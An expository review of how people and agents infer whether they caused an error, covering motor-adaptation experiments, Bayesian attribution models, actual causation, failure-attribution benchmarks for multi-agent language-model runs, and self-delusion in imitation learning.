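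If the disc was 10 degrees off and the person's answer shifted 5.7 degrees towards it, Wilke and colleagues counted the person as attributing 57% of the error to internal causes. They took any shift that remained on the next trial, which had no disc, as recalibration of the person's own predictions. The first and third columns of figures below are theirs, and the others are calculated from them.

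| Rotation | Share attributed to oneself | In degrees | Share kept on the next trial | In degrees | Kept ÷ attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.57 | 5.7 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| 20° | 0.38 | 7.6 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 0.37 |
| 40° | 0.19 | 7.6 | 0.07 | 2.8 | 0.37 |

People kept just over a third of the part they attributed to themselves at each rotation size, even though the rotation quadrupled. The relation between attribution and recalibration also held among trials with the same rotation, so it wasn't only a by-product of error size. For example, when someone attributed more of a 20-degree rotation to themselves than usual, they recalibrated more afterwards. Their next movement also tended to shift in the compensating direction.

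People attributed 54% of the 5-degree rotations to themselves but showed no reliable recalibration. Wilke and colleagues suggest that people may ignore errors too small to distinguish from noise, but acknowledge that the method may have missed a small effect. Each person had only about 20 trials at each angle.

The attributed share measures how far the disc pulled participants' answers. Nobody asked them what had caused the error, and an observer who averaged sight and proprioception without considering causes would also show a pull. The drop in the share from 57% to 19% as the disc moved further away is harder to explain by such averaging, unless the disc also became harder to locate.

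### Ignoring one's own noise

In Wilke and colleagues' account, people learn from errors with internal causes. Kim, Chua and Hu (2025), in *Causal inference, prediction and state estimation in sensorimotor learning*, seem to have found the opposite. Sixteen people slid a pen quickly towards a target 9 cm away. They could see a cursor but not their hand, and on alternate trials the computer rotated the cursor's path by 0, 2 or 4 degrees in either direction. People's own random errors covered a similar range, so the imposed and self-produced parts of each error were comparable in size.

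The researchers measured learning by subtracting the direction of the reach before a rotated reach from the direction of the reach after it. If they had used the rotated reach as the baseline, its random error would have affected both sides of the comparison. After a reach that strays far to the right, the next one is usually further to the left, even if the person has learned nothing.

The next reach shifted 0.594 degrees the other way for each degree of imposed rotation, but only 0.043 degrees for each degree of motor noise. The rotation explained 99.1% of the variance in the averaged corrections, and motor noise 0.2%. The experiment replicated an earlier one by Ranjan and Smith.

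A cursor 4 degrees off target looks the same whether the computer or the hand put it there. To tell these apart, people need to know where the hand actually went. Kim, Chua and Hu's model, called PIECE (Parsing of Internal and External Causes of Error), gives the observer three cues:

- *x*ᵥ, the seen position of the cursor, with noise σᵥ
- *x*ₚ, the felt position of the hand, with noise σₚ
- *x*ᵤ, the hand position predicted from the efference copy, with noise σᵤ

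The last two cues both centre on the true hand position, so they combine into a single cue *x*꜀ with variance σ꜀², where 1/σ꜀² = 1/σₚ² + 1/σᵤ². The observer also knows that their reaches usually have a bias *b* and a spread σₕ. Together these give a best estimate *m* of the hand's position, with variance *s*²:

*m* = *s*²(*b*/σₕ² + *x*꜀/σ꜀²), where 1/*s*² = 1/σₕ² + 1/σ꜀².

If nothing has rotated the cursor, it should appear near *m*, with variance *V* = *s*² + σᵥ². If something has, the observer expects the rotation to come from a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σᵣ, so the cursor's position has variance *V* + σᵣ². The two possibilities start out equally probable, and after the integrals in the paper the posterior reduces to

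*P* = N(*x*ᵥ; *m*, *V* + σᵣ²) / [N(*x*ᵥ; *m*, *V* + σᵣ²) + N(*x*ᵥ; *m*, *V*)].

The observer then estimates the rotation and corrects by

*r̂* = *P* *K* *z*, where *K* = σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σᵥ²).

Here *z* is a noisy measurement of the rotation itself. The next reach goes to *b* − *r̂*, plus new motor noise.

In this example, σₕ = 2 degrees, σ꜀ = 0.5, σᵥ = 2 and σᵣ = 4, there is no bias, and every cue and measurement equals its average. If the hand goes straight and the computer rotates the cursor by 4 degrees, *P* is 0.67, *K* is 0.8 and the correction is about 2.1 degrees. If the hand itself strays by 4 degrees and the cursor follows it, the cursor ends equally far from the target, but *P* is 0.31 and the measured rotation and correction are both zero.

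PIECE fitted each of the 16 people's data better than three other models, including Wei and Körding's. Those models bring the perceived hand back to the target, so they also correct for motor noise. Wei and Körding had studied errors of about 4 to 58 degrees and weren't trying to separate motor noise from imposed error.

PIECE succeeds largely because of *z*, the observer's measurement of the rotation, which Kim, Chua and Hu assume is unbiased and already excludes the hand's own error. They acknowledge that correcting a fixed fraction of the rotation would also reproduce the difference between imposed errors and noise. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people correct for the imposed part of an error, but weaker evidence that they do it by calculating *P*.

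### Two meanings of "internal"

The two studies use "internal" differently. Kim, Chua and Hu use it for errors caused by random motor noise on one reach, while Wilke and colleagues use it for lasting changes in a person's own body or predictions, for example from growth, fatigue or disease. A person can ignore the noise and still correct for the lasting changes, because only the lasting changes will affect the next movement.

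External causes can be brief or lasting too:

| Cause of the error | Likely to affect the next movement? | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Random wobble of the hand | No | Ignore it |
| Tired arm | Yes | Correct all movements of that arm |
| Gust of wind | No | Ignore it |
| New glasses | Yes, while wearing them | Correct while wearing them |

How much to correct depends on whether the cause will last. Suppose a disturbance has variance σ_d², its size on one trial has a correlation ρ with its size on the next, and noise with variance σ_ε² hides it. After an error *e*, the best correction for the next movement is

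ρ × σ_d² / (σ_d² + σ_ε²) × *e*.

If ρ is zero, there is nothing to correct, whether the cause is internal or external. Otherwise, that distinction determines where a correction should apply, as in the example of the thrown stone.

By this standard, people in both experiments corrected too much. Wilke and colleagues drew each rotation at random, so it gave no information about the next. Kim, Chua and Hu followed every rotated trial with an unrotated one, so each correction sent the next reach off target. PIECE describes this behaviour, but its correction would be optimal only if rotations lasted from one trial to the next. Outside the laboratory, a mismatch between hand and eye usually lasts, which may be why people correct for it by default.

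### Errors that people know are not theirs

Zhang and colleagues tested causal inference with the error clamp, in which the cursor moves outward with the hand but always in the same wrong direction, wherever the person points. Participants know they don't control its direction and are told to ignore it. Their reaches still drift in the opposite direction, which is hard to explain if adaptation depends on what people believe about the cause.

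In the main experiment, 84 people were split into seven groups, and each group saw one clamp angle between 2 and 95 degrees. Adaptation rose steeply with angle at small angles, was about the same at 8, 16 and 32 degrees, and was smaller but still substantial at 64 and 95. Wei and Körding's model predicts too little adaptation at large angles because its probability that an error is relevant falls too quickly as the angle grows. The model explained 71% of the variance in the course of learning, compared with 97.5% for Zhang and colleagues' own model.

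That model has no causal hypotheses. The person estimates where their hand is by averaging the cursor, proprioception and the predicted movement, weighting each by its reliability, then corrects a fraction of the gap between this estimate and the target. Large errors have less influence because the eyes stay on the target and a distant cursor is hard to locate. Zhang and colleagues measured this separately in 18 people and found that visual uncertainty was about 1.85 degrees plus 0.31 times the cursor's angle, which makes it about seven times as large at 64 degrees as at 4.

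They then blurred the cursor. In the causal model, blur makes a small error less relevant but can make a large one more relevant, because an observer who sees less clearly tolerates bigger gaps, so blur could increase learning from large errors. In the averaging model, blur always reduces learning, and the proportional loss is greatest for large errors. With the fitted values, raising visual uncertainty by half reduces the cursor's pull by 28% at 4 degrees, 46% at 16 and 54% at 64. When 19 people did the task, blur clearly reduced learning at 16 and 64 degrees but had no reliable effect at 4.

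These results count against Wei and Körding's 2009 model more than against causal inference in general. That model keeps visual noise constant, while PIECE lets it grow with the cursor's distance from the target, an idea it takes from Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' own averaging model treats a stray hand as an error to correct, and PIECE outperformed it for all 16 people. No single model yet explains both the ignored noise and the whole range of clamp angles.

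Kim, Morehead and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction*, had already found that corrections depend on error size only below 6 degrees. They proposed a limit on how much the motor system can change after one movement. Such a limit would make corrections level off as errors grow, without any judgement about causes, but it doesn't explain why Zhang and colleagues found less adaptation at the largest angles.

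### Correcting without noticing

If the same judgement about an error's cause guided both movement and conscious report, people should notice the errors they correct. Kim, Darley and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating the behavioral and computational features of implicit motor learning*, tested both in the same 16 people. In one session, people reached for a target while the computer rotated the cursor by up to 10 degrees on alternate trials. In the other, they also said after each reach whether the computer had rotated the cursor.

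People corrected about half of even a 1-degree rotation, and again almost none of their own noise. But they couldn't reliably report a rotation until it reached 3.62 degrees. The researchers defined "reliably" as a sensitivity *d*′ of 1, where

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

and *z* converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. This corresponds to about 69% correct answers for someone with no bias towards yes or no. How strongly a person corrected did not predict how well they detected rotations, though 16 people are too few to rule out a modest link.

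The gap between 1 degree and 3.62 degrees is smaller than it looks, because the first figure comes from averaging over many trials, while the second describes how well people can judge a single trial. The natural variation between two reaches has a standard deviation of about 2.9 degrees, given the participants' motor noise, so a half-degree correction is a signal of only about 0.17 standard deviations per trial. If *d*′ grew in proportion to the rotation, the reports would have a *d*′ of about 0.28 at 1 degree, and a single correction would be no more informative about such a small rotation than a single report. This doesn't show that corrections and reports use the same signal, since motor noise may hide a much more precise correction.

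The model comparison is better evidence for a split between adaptation and explicit reports. Kim, Darley and colleagues compared PIECE with a simpler comparison rule. Under this rule, the observer corrects a fixed fraction of the difference between the seen and felt positions, *d* = *x*ᵥ − *x*ₚ, if |*d*| exceeds a threshold, and otherwise corrects nothing. The comparison rule fitted the adaptation data better than PIECE for all 16 people. PIECE fitted the explicit reports better than the comparison rule for all 16, and better than a rule based on vision alone for 15.

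People therefore seem to combine their cues with prior expectations when they judge what happened, but use a shortcut when they adjust their movements. The shortcut still separates the two kinds of error, because subtracting the felt position from the seen one removes the hand's own error. This is close to the comparator model, which works well for movement but is not enough to explain judgements about causes.

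The result for adaptation has weaknesses. A fixed fraction can't explain why corrections level off after large errors, and only the 10-degree rotations were clearly large enough to show this. PIECE had also changed since 2025. In the 2026 equations, the observer estimates the size of the rotation from the cursor and the usual spread of reaches, without using the felt position of the hand on that trial. With the numbers from the earlier example, this version corrects 1.8 degrees of a 4-degree rotation but also 0.8 degrees of a 4-degree stray reach. Correcting for stray reaches may have worsened PIECE's fit, and a version that used the felt position for both steps would make the comparison fairer.

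Explicit reports also vary with the task. In an earlier experiment by Gaffin-Cahn, Hudson and Landy, people seemed to judge rotations from vision alone. They saw their true hand position after each trial, which may have taught them to rely on vision.

### When someone interferes with the reward

Izawa and Shadmehr (2011), in *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, distinguish the sensory consequences of a movement from its usefulness to the person making it. Either can differ from what the person predicted. As with a misplaced cursor, the person may have caused a disappointing reward by choosing poorly, or something else may have caused it.

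In *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (Dorfman et al., 2019), participants made choices whose outcomes a hidden agent sometimes changed, and judged whether the agent had interfered. When the agent tended to cause bad outcomes, participants learned less from bad outcomes than from good ones. When it tended to cause good outcomes, the pattern reversed, which self-serving bias alone would not explain.

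A small example shows why this is rational. Suppose a person digs in a mine that yields gold with probability *v*, but believes that a thief empties the bucket on a fraction *h* of trips. If the bucket is empty, the probability that the thief took the contents or would have taken them is

P(thief | empty) = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *v*)).

With *h* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.7 this is 0.59, so the person should lower their estimate of the mine by only 41% as much as they would without a thief. A full bucket rules out the thief, so the person should give it full weight. If the hidden agent sometimes adds gold instead, full buckets become ambiguous and the person should give full weight to empty ones.

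This way of learning depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the bucket comes back full half the time. Someone who follows the rule and believes in the thief will come to value the mine at 0.5 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. That is correct if the thief exists. If there is no thief, the mine yields gold only half the time, and the person may turn down a better offer to keep digging there. More digging won't reveal the mistake, because a good mine with a thief and a mediocre mine without one fill the bucket equally often.

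## Applying the model to an AI agent with a complete log

A software agent with a complete action log can look up every command it issued, so the probability that it performed a given action is always 1 or 0. The agent must still infer whether a command it issued caused the change it observed.

The timing model for key presses and tones carries over to that question almost term by term:

| Key press and tone | Command and changed file |
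|---|---|
| Sensed time of the press | Time of the log entry |
| Sensed time of the tone | Time at which the file changed |
| Expected delay and jitter | How long the command usually takes, and how much that varies |
| Predicted sensation | Which files the command should change, and how |
| Own-action prior | Share of such changes that the agent's commands cause |
| Unrelated tone, equally likely at any time | Edit by a person or another program, equally likely at any time |

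This translation is a construction from the perceptual model, and existing coding agents don't necessarily judge their effects this way.

Let *t* be the time from the command to the change, μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of the command's usual delay, *T* the length of the period in which an external change could fall, and *p* the own-action prior. Then

P(own | *t*) = *p* N(*t*; μ, σ²) / [*p* N(*t*; μ, σ²) + (1 − *p*) / *T*].

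Legaspi and Toyoizumi's model reduces to this formula when neither signal has noise. An agent with exact times would therefore show no intentional binding, and the ratio *r* would equal the odds of causation instead of overstating them, as it did for people.

### A file that changes after a command

Suppose a command normally changes a file after 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 second. An external change is equally likely at any moment in the 60 seconds after the command, and the own-action prior is 0.5. If the file changes at 4 seconds, the densities are 0.242 for the command and 1/60, or 0.0167, for an external cause:

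P(own | 4 s) = (0.5 × 0.242) / (0.5 × 0.242 + 0.5 × 0.0167) ≈ 0.94.

At 7 seconds the command's density has dropped to 0.000134:

P(own | 7 s) = (0.5 × 0.000134) / (0.5 × 0.000134 + 0.5 × 0.0167) ≈ 0.008.

The agent's own command is the more likely cause if the change occurs between about 0.5 and 5.5 seconds. Even at exactly 3 seconds, the probability that the command caused the change is only 0.96, because someone else's edit could also occur then.

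The place and form of a change are also evidence. If they don't depend on the timing once the cause is fixed, the agent can multiply the likelihoods. With the earlier figures for the tidying command, a change that affects only spacing is nine times as likely under the command as under an outside edit. At 4 seconds, such a change raises the probability that the command was the cause from 0.94 to 0.99, whereas a renamed function lowers it to 0.62. At 7 seconds, a change of spacing raises it only to 0.07. If the command can't write to the file's folder, its likelihood is zero, so the probability that it caused the change is zero whatever the timing.

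An agent has usually issued several commands that might explain a change. Give command *i* a prior *p*ᵢ, a starting time *t*ᵢ and its own mean and standard deviation, and let *p*₀ be the prior for an external cause. Measuring *t* from the first command,

P(command *i* | *t*) = *p*ᵢ N(*t* − *t*ᵢ; μᵢ, σᵢ²) / [Σⱼ *p*ⱼ N(*t* − *t*ⱼ; μⱼ, σⱼ²) + *p*₀ / *T*].

Say the agent started a build 2 seconds after the tidying command, and builds rewrite the same file after 4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2. With a prior of one third for each cause, the probabilities are:

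| Cause | Change at 4 s | Change at 7 s |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying command | 0.64 | less than 0.001 |
| Build | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| External | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The change at 7 seconds, which looked almost certainly external, is now probably the agent's own. An agent that overlooked the build would confidently and wrongly attribute the change to an external cause. For the change at 4 seconds, the agent can be 96% sure that it was responsible, which is enough to decide whether to stop and ask the user about an unexpected edit. But it can be only 64% sure which command made the change, which is too uncertain to decide which one to undo.

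The number of possible explanations grows quickly with the number of changes. If each of five changes could have been caused by any of three commands or by something external, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible explanations. The agent could avoid this by judging each change separately, but it would lose useful evidence. A tidying command often alters many files at once, so evidence that it changed one file is also evidence about whether it changed the others.

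### A simulated agent with a prior about its own hand

*The Effect of Prior Knowledge on the Sense of Agency* (Tan, 2020), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, comes close to implementing the model directly, though with simulated movements instead of files. It recreates the moving rubber-hand illusion for an artificial agent. In the human version, a person moves a hidden hand, and a visible rubber hand joined to it by a stick moves at the same time. The person comes to feel in control of the rubber hand.

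Tan's agent observes three masses on springs and dampers. One stands for its real hand and the other two for rubber hands. The agent applies a force to the real hand and knows what that force is, much as a coding agent knows its commands. It also knows in advance that it controls exactly one mass, but it has to work out which one.

Tan first estimated the link between force and motion with ordinary least squares, which gives a yes-or-no answer about each mass. Tan then used expectation-maximization, which sorts the observations into those that the agent's force influenced and those that it didn't, and gives a probability for each. The prior generally improved the agent's judgement when the masses were easy to tell apart. In noisy settings, it generally pushed the agent towards the wrong mass when the masses moved in step, but helped in one setting where they moved out of step.

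The prior was correct, since the agent always controlled exactly one mass. It misled the agent because it required choosing one mass even when the data couldn't identify which. A coding agent that assumed one of its own commands must have changed the file would make a worse mistake, because it would attribute every outside edit to itself.

The thesis is weaker evidence about how much the prior helps. One of its main comparisons is between expectation-maximization with the prior and least squares without it, so both the method and the prior differ. Averaged over 1,000 trials, least squares was more accurate over the whole simulation, and expectation-maximization was more accurate only in the final part.

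### What exact records leave uncertain

Digital records can be exact, although timestamps sometimes aren't. When they are exact, a coding agent's observations have no sensory noise, unlike a person's view of a blurred cursor or perception of a faint tone. The agent's uncertainty is in its model of the environment, which covers how long commands take, what they change and what else is running.

Under the normal curve in the file example, long delays are almost impossible, but real commands sometimes wait for a busy disk or a slow network. Suppose that 5% of runs stall and are then equally likely to finish at any point in the 60 seconds. At 4 seconds, the probability that the agent caused the change only falls from 0.94 to 0.93. At 7 seconds it rises from 0.008 to 0.054, and at 10 seconds from about one in two billion to one in 21. The records are the same in both versions, so these differences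 come entirely from the assumption about rare stalls, which the agent may have had few chances to check.

The file's exact contents are similarly limited as evidence. If the agent kept the old version, it can work out what the tidying command should have produced and compare that with the new version character by character. A perfect match rules out nearly every edit a person would make by hand. But if a colleague's editor runs the same tidying program on every save, both causes would produce the same text, and the agent has only the timing and the prior to tell them apart. Other copies of the same agent are especially hard to rule out by comparing contents, since they tend to issue similar commands.

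The formula also treats external causes as independent of what the agent does, which is often unrealistic. Many projects have a background program that reformats a file as soon as anyone saves it. If the agent saves a file and its spacing changes a second later, the agent might conclude that it had nothing to do with the change, because the log contains no reformatting command. But the program changed the spacing only because the agent saved the file.

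### Joint and redundant causes

In that case "own" and "external" are both right, but the formula treats them as mutually exclusive, so their probabilities have to add up to 1. The same problem arises when an agent renames a function while a user adds a line that calls it by its old name. Either edit alone would have been harmless, but together they break the program. Splitting the blame equally gives each a probability of 0.5, which looks like uncertainty about the cause even if the agent knows exactly what happened.

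One remedy is to replace the single variable with two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the agent's action contributed and one for whether something external did. This gives four possibilities, including "both" and "neither", and each needs a prior and a likelihood.

The agent also needs a rule for what counts as contributing. The simplest is the counterfactual test, which counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Both the renaming and the new line pass, since the program would have worked if either one had been absent.

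The counterfactual test fails when causes are redundant. Suppose an agent runs a clean-up command that deletes an old file after 3 seconds. A scheduled job runs at 10 seconds and would have deleted the file if it were still there. The file would have disappeared even without the agent's command, so by the test the agent didn't cause the deletion, even though its command deleted the file.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of *actual causation*, meaning what caused a particular event, deals with this by writing down how each event depends on the others. Let *A* be 1 if the agent runs its command and *J* be 1 if the job runs. Then:

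- the agent deletes the file (*D*ₐ = 1) if *A* = 1
- the job deletes the file (*D*ⱼ = 1) if *J* = 1 and *D*ₐ = 0
- the file is gone (*F* = 1) if *D*ₐ = 1 or *D*ⱼ = 1.

In the actual case, *A*, *J*, *D*ₐ and *F* were all 1 and *D*ⱼ was 0. The plain counterfactual test sets *A* to 0 and lets everything else follow, so *D*ⱼ becomes 1 and the file is still deleted. Halpern and Pearl allow some variables to stay at their actual values. The job deleted nothing, so we can hold *D*ⱼ at 0 while setting *A* to 0. The file then survives, which makes the agent's command an actual cause. The job doesn't pass in the same way, because with *J* set to 0 the agent's command still deletes the file, and holding other variables at their actual values can't prevent that.

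A tie is harder to judge, such as when the agent and a user introduce different bugs and either one alone would make the tests fail. Neither edit prevented the other from having its effect, so there is nothing useful to hold fixed. Under earlier versions of the definition, each edit is a cause, while under Halpern's later version the two edits together are the cause and each is part of it.

An agent can cause an outcome in this sense without intending it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses models of the same kind to define when an agent intends an outcome. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car too. He knew the fire would destroy the car but didn't intend that, because he would have lit it even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The paper proves that if an agent intentionally causes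 an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The converse is false, as the example of the car shows. An agent that searches its log only for the changes it meant to make will therefore fail to identify side effects it caused.

### How far a full record settles who caused a failure

Research on *failure attribution* tests how well language models can find causes in a written record. When a team of AI agents fails at a task, a judge model reads the record of the run and names the agent and the step responsible. This is harder than explaining why a file changed, and the judge is usually assessing other agents' work. But the record lists what every agent did, so the judge's mistakes can't be due to actions missing from the record.

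Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, the first widely used benchmark, with 184 failed runs from 127 systems. They use a counterfactual test, in which an error is decisive if the run would succeed once the mistaken action is replaced with a correct one and the later steps adjust so that they are correct too. If several errors qualify, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

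This rule settles the redundant case by convention. If steps 3 and 8 each contain an error that would ruin the task, the rule assigns all the blame to step 3. Correcting step 3 saves the task because the later steps adjust as well, whereas correcting only step 8 leaves the earlier error in place.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They blame the step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact at step 3 and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 5, Zhang and colleagues would blame step 3, while Chen and colleagues would blame step 5. Both events were necessary for the failure, and a better record wouldn't settle which one to blame.

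The table shows the best scores from Zhang and colleagues' original tests and from two newer comparisons, in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) and *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The two scores in each row may come from different methods. In the Who&When rows, the judges did not see the correct answer to the task.

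| Failed runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams, 2025 | 51.1% | 16.6% |
| The same runs, 2026 | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built team, 2025 | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| The same runs, 2026 | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| Who&When Pro (a newer benchmark), 2026 | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| TraceElephant, 2026 | 70.8% | 38.4% |

The best judge of 2025 did worse than chance on the automatically assembled runs, where random guessing finds the right step 19.1% of the time. Even now, judges miss the labelled step in almost half of those runs and in most of the hand-built team's runs. Bakish and colleagues' best system comes within three steps of the label in 84% of the automatically assembled runs, but those have at most ten steps, so a margin of three covers much of the run.

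Some of the remaining errors come from information missing from the record. Who&When is close to a complete action log in the sense used here, but it leaves out the instructions and messages each agent was reading when it acted. The agents' outputs alone can't show whether an agent reasoned badly or reasoned well from bad information. When Chen and colleagues gave a judge only outputs, it found the right agent in 54% of runs and the right step in 17%. Adding the inputs and a description of the system raised these figures to 66% and 30%. Rerunning parts of the task raised the step score slightly further, to 33%.

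The labels are also open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours on their annotations and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who marked every faulty step in 289 runs differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to start by writing code. The paper attributes the low scores to benchmarks that allow only one answer rather than to weak models.

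That conclusion goes too far. Zhang and colleagues' simplest method, which shows the judge the whole record at once, found the labelled step in 13.5% of the automatically assembled runs with GPT-4o as the judge. Bakish and colleagues got 46.4% from the same approach with a newer model, Opus 5. The labels had not changed, so weak models must explain much of the earlier result. Experts also disagree less on some tasks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that annotators' agreement on the critical step had a kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) for customer-service runs that averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for coding runs that averaged 120.

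Many failures have no decisive action. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs of a simulated customer-service agent, looking for a step that put the goal out of reach. They found such a step in only 66 runs (11%). In the rest, the agent had stopped too early or handed the task to a human while success was still possible. These failures were caused by something the agent didn't do, which a log doesn't record.

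By convention, the label on these runs marks the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. A rule that always picks the last step, without reading anything, is therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on Naagarajan and Streif's data. It does little better than chance on the failures with a confirmed decisive step. Other benchmarks have similar flaws. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro contains cues that give away the answer, which makes the high step score in the table hard to interpret. On another benchmark, Aegis, a rule that blames every agent in every run scores the same as GPT-4.1 on one standard measure.

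Sometimes none of the agents is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Excluding such runs makes sense for a test of who erred, but it removes examples of the external causes that an agent judging its own effects most needs to recognise.

Judges do much better when the true cause is certain and the log contains it. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 216 faulty runs in which one component chooses the wrong record to update, and the mistake stays hidden until a later step acts on it. With the full log, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both found the original step in 97.2% of runs, and the other three models scored between 33.8% and 90.3%. The same five models scored only 9.6% to 24.3% on natural failures from TraceElephant, though Zhu and Pu had shortened the longer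 inputs. When they removed the component's choice from the synthetic logs, none of the models found the original step in any run, and they nearly always picked the later step where the mistake took effect.

Zhu and Pu also made pairs of runs with different origins but identical visible records. The two origins then have equal likelihoods, so the posterior is the same as the prior and the right response is that the evidence is insufficient. The models were instructed to respond this way, but on the more detailed of these records DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and Opus 5 in 12.5%. Telling the models to rule out other origins before answering reduced the rate to 38.9% for GPT-5.5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Opus 5, but left the other two at 100%. It also increased the share of cases with sufficient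 evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer, from 24% to 34%.

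## Why an agent's own outputs are not evidence about the world

Suppose a coding agent has to set how long a program waits for a server to reply. It doesn't know the right value, so it guesses 30 seconds, saves that in a settings file, and later reads the file again. If a user had chosen 30, the number would be evidence about the server, because the user may know how slow it is, but the agent's own guess adds no information. An agent that mistakes its guess for the user's choice will think it has learned something about the server, and may base later decisions on that.

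If the program then runs without errors, that is evidence that 30 seconds is long enough, no matter who chose the number. The agent can learn from the results of its action, but not from having chosen it.

### Conditioning and intervening

Let θ be something the agent can't see, such as the speed of the server, *a* an action and *o* what the agent observes afterwards. An informed person's action depends on θ, so anyone who sees the action should change their belief about θ. This is ordinary conditioning. An agent that chooses without knowing θ should leave its own choice out of the calculation and treat it as an intervention, which Judea Pearl's notation writes as do(*a*). The two update rules are

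conditioning: P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

intervening: P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", since the final division by the total is left out. The rules differ only in the term P(*a* | θ), the probability that an informed person would have chosen this action.

### The prize and the frog

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show what happens when an agent uses the wrong rule. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from a record of many such games, which lists only the box the expert opened and what was in it.

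The model then has to play without knowing where the prize is. Experts open each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. Before it looks inside, the two rules give these probabilities that box 1 holds the prize:

conditioning: (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

intervening: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

The first answer would be right for a spectator who had watched the expert choose box 1. But the model chose the box itself and would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had happened to pick that one, so its answer is a delusion. More data wouldn't help, because the model already predicts experts perfectly.

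We can extend the example to an agent that is unsure who made the pick. Let π be the probability that an informed expert made it, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the agent itself would pick *a*. Then

P(θ | *a*) ∝ P(θ) × [π P(*a* | θ) + (1 − π) *Q*(*a*)].

With π = 0.4, the two positions of the prize get

box 1: 0.5 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.35

box 2: 0.5 × (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.15,

so the agent should believe with probability 0.7 that the prize is in box 1. Setting π to 1 gives conditioning, and setting it to 0 gives intervening.

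### Why bad results may not correct the error

Opening the box ends the delusion at once, but noisier feedback may never end it. Ortega and colleagues also simulate five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time, and the other four each pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time.

Suppose the model plays machine 3 first and wins nothing. A loss is a third as likely if machine 3 is the best, so the odds that it is the best should fall to a third of what they were. But a model that treats its own choice as an expert's also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Together, the two updates double the odds that machine 3 is the best, even though the model lost.

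| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Belief that it is the best, conditioning | Belief that it is the best, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

A win would multiply the odds by 18, so no result can lower this model's confidence in a machine it keeps playing. In two of Ortega and colleagues' three runs with conditioning, the model settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs with intervening, it tried more machines and ended up mostly playing the best one.

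In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) call this repetition "latching". In one setting of a similar game, the conditioning learner still chose correctly only one time in five after 2,000 plays, no better than chance. The intervening learner matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. The researchers calculated both learners' beliefs exactly, so poor training can't explain the difference.

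They also found that a small change in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could decide whether the conditioning learner recovered. If the slot machines' results pointed to the right answer 95% of the time instead of 75%, a loss would multiply the odds by 6/19, or about 0.3, and the model would soon stop choosing a bad machine. Less reliable experts also make latching less likely, because each choice shifts the odds less.

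### Mistaking someone else's action for one's own

The opposite mistake is to take an expert's action for one's own, which discards real evidence. If an expert picks box 1 and the agent thinks it made the pick itself, its belief stays at 0.5 when it should be 1. With the slot machines, the mistake can even move the belief in the wrong direction. If an expert plays machine 3 and loses, a spectator's belief that machine 3 is the best should still rise from 0.20 to 0.33, because the expert chose it. An agent that thinks it made the play itself lowers that belief to 0.08.

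To compare the costs of the two mistakes, we can score each belief by its surprise, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better. The average scores for the box game are:

| Who picked the box | Agent treats the pick as the expert's | Agent is unsure (π = 0.4) | Agent treats the pick as its own |
|---|---|---|---|
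| Expert | 0 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Agent | Infinite | 1.13 | 1 |

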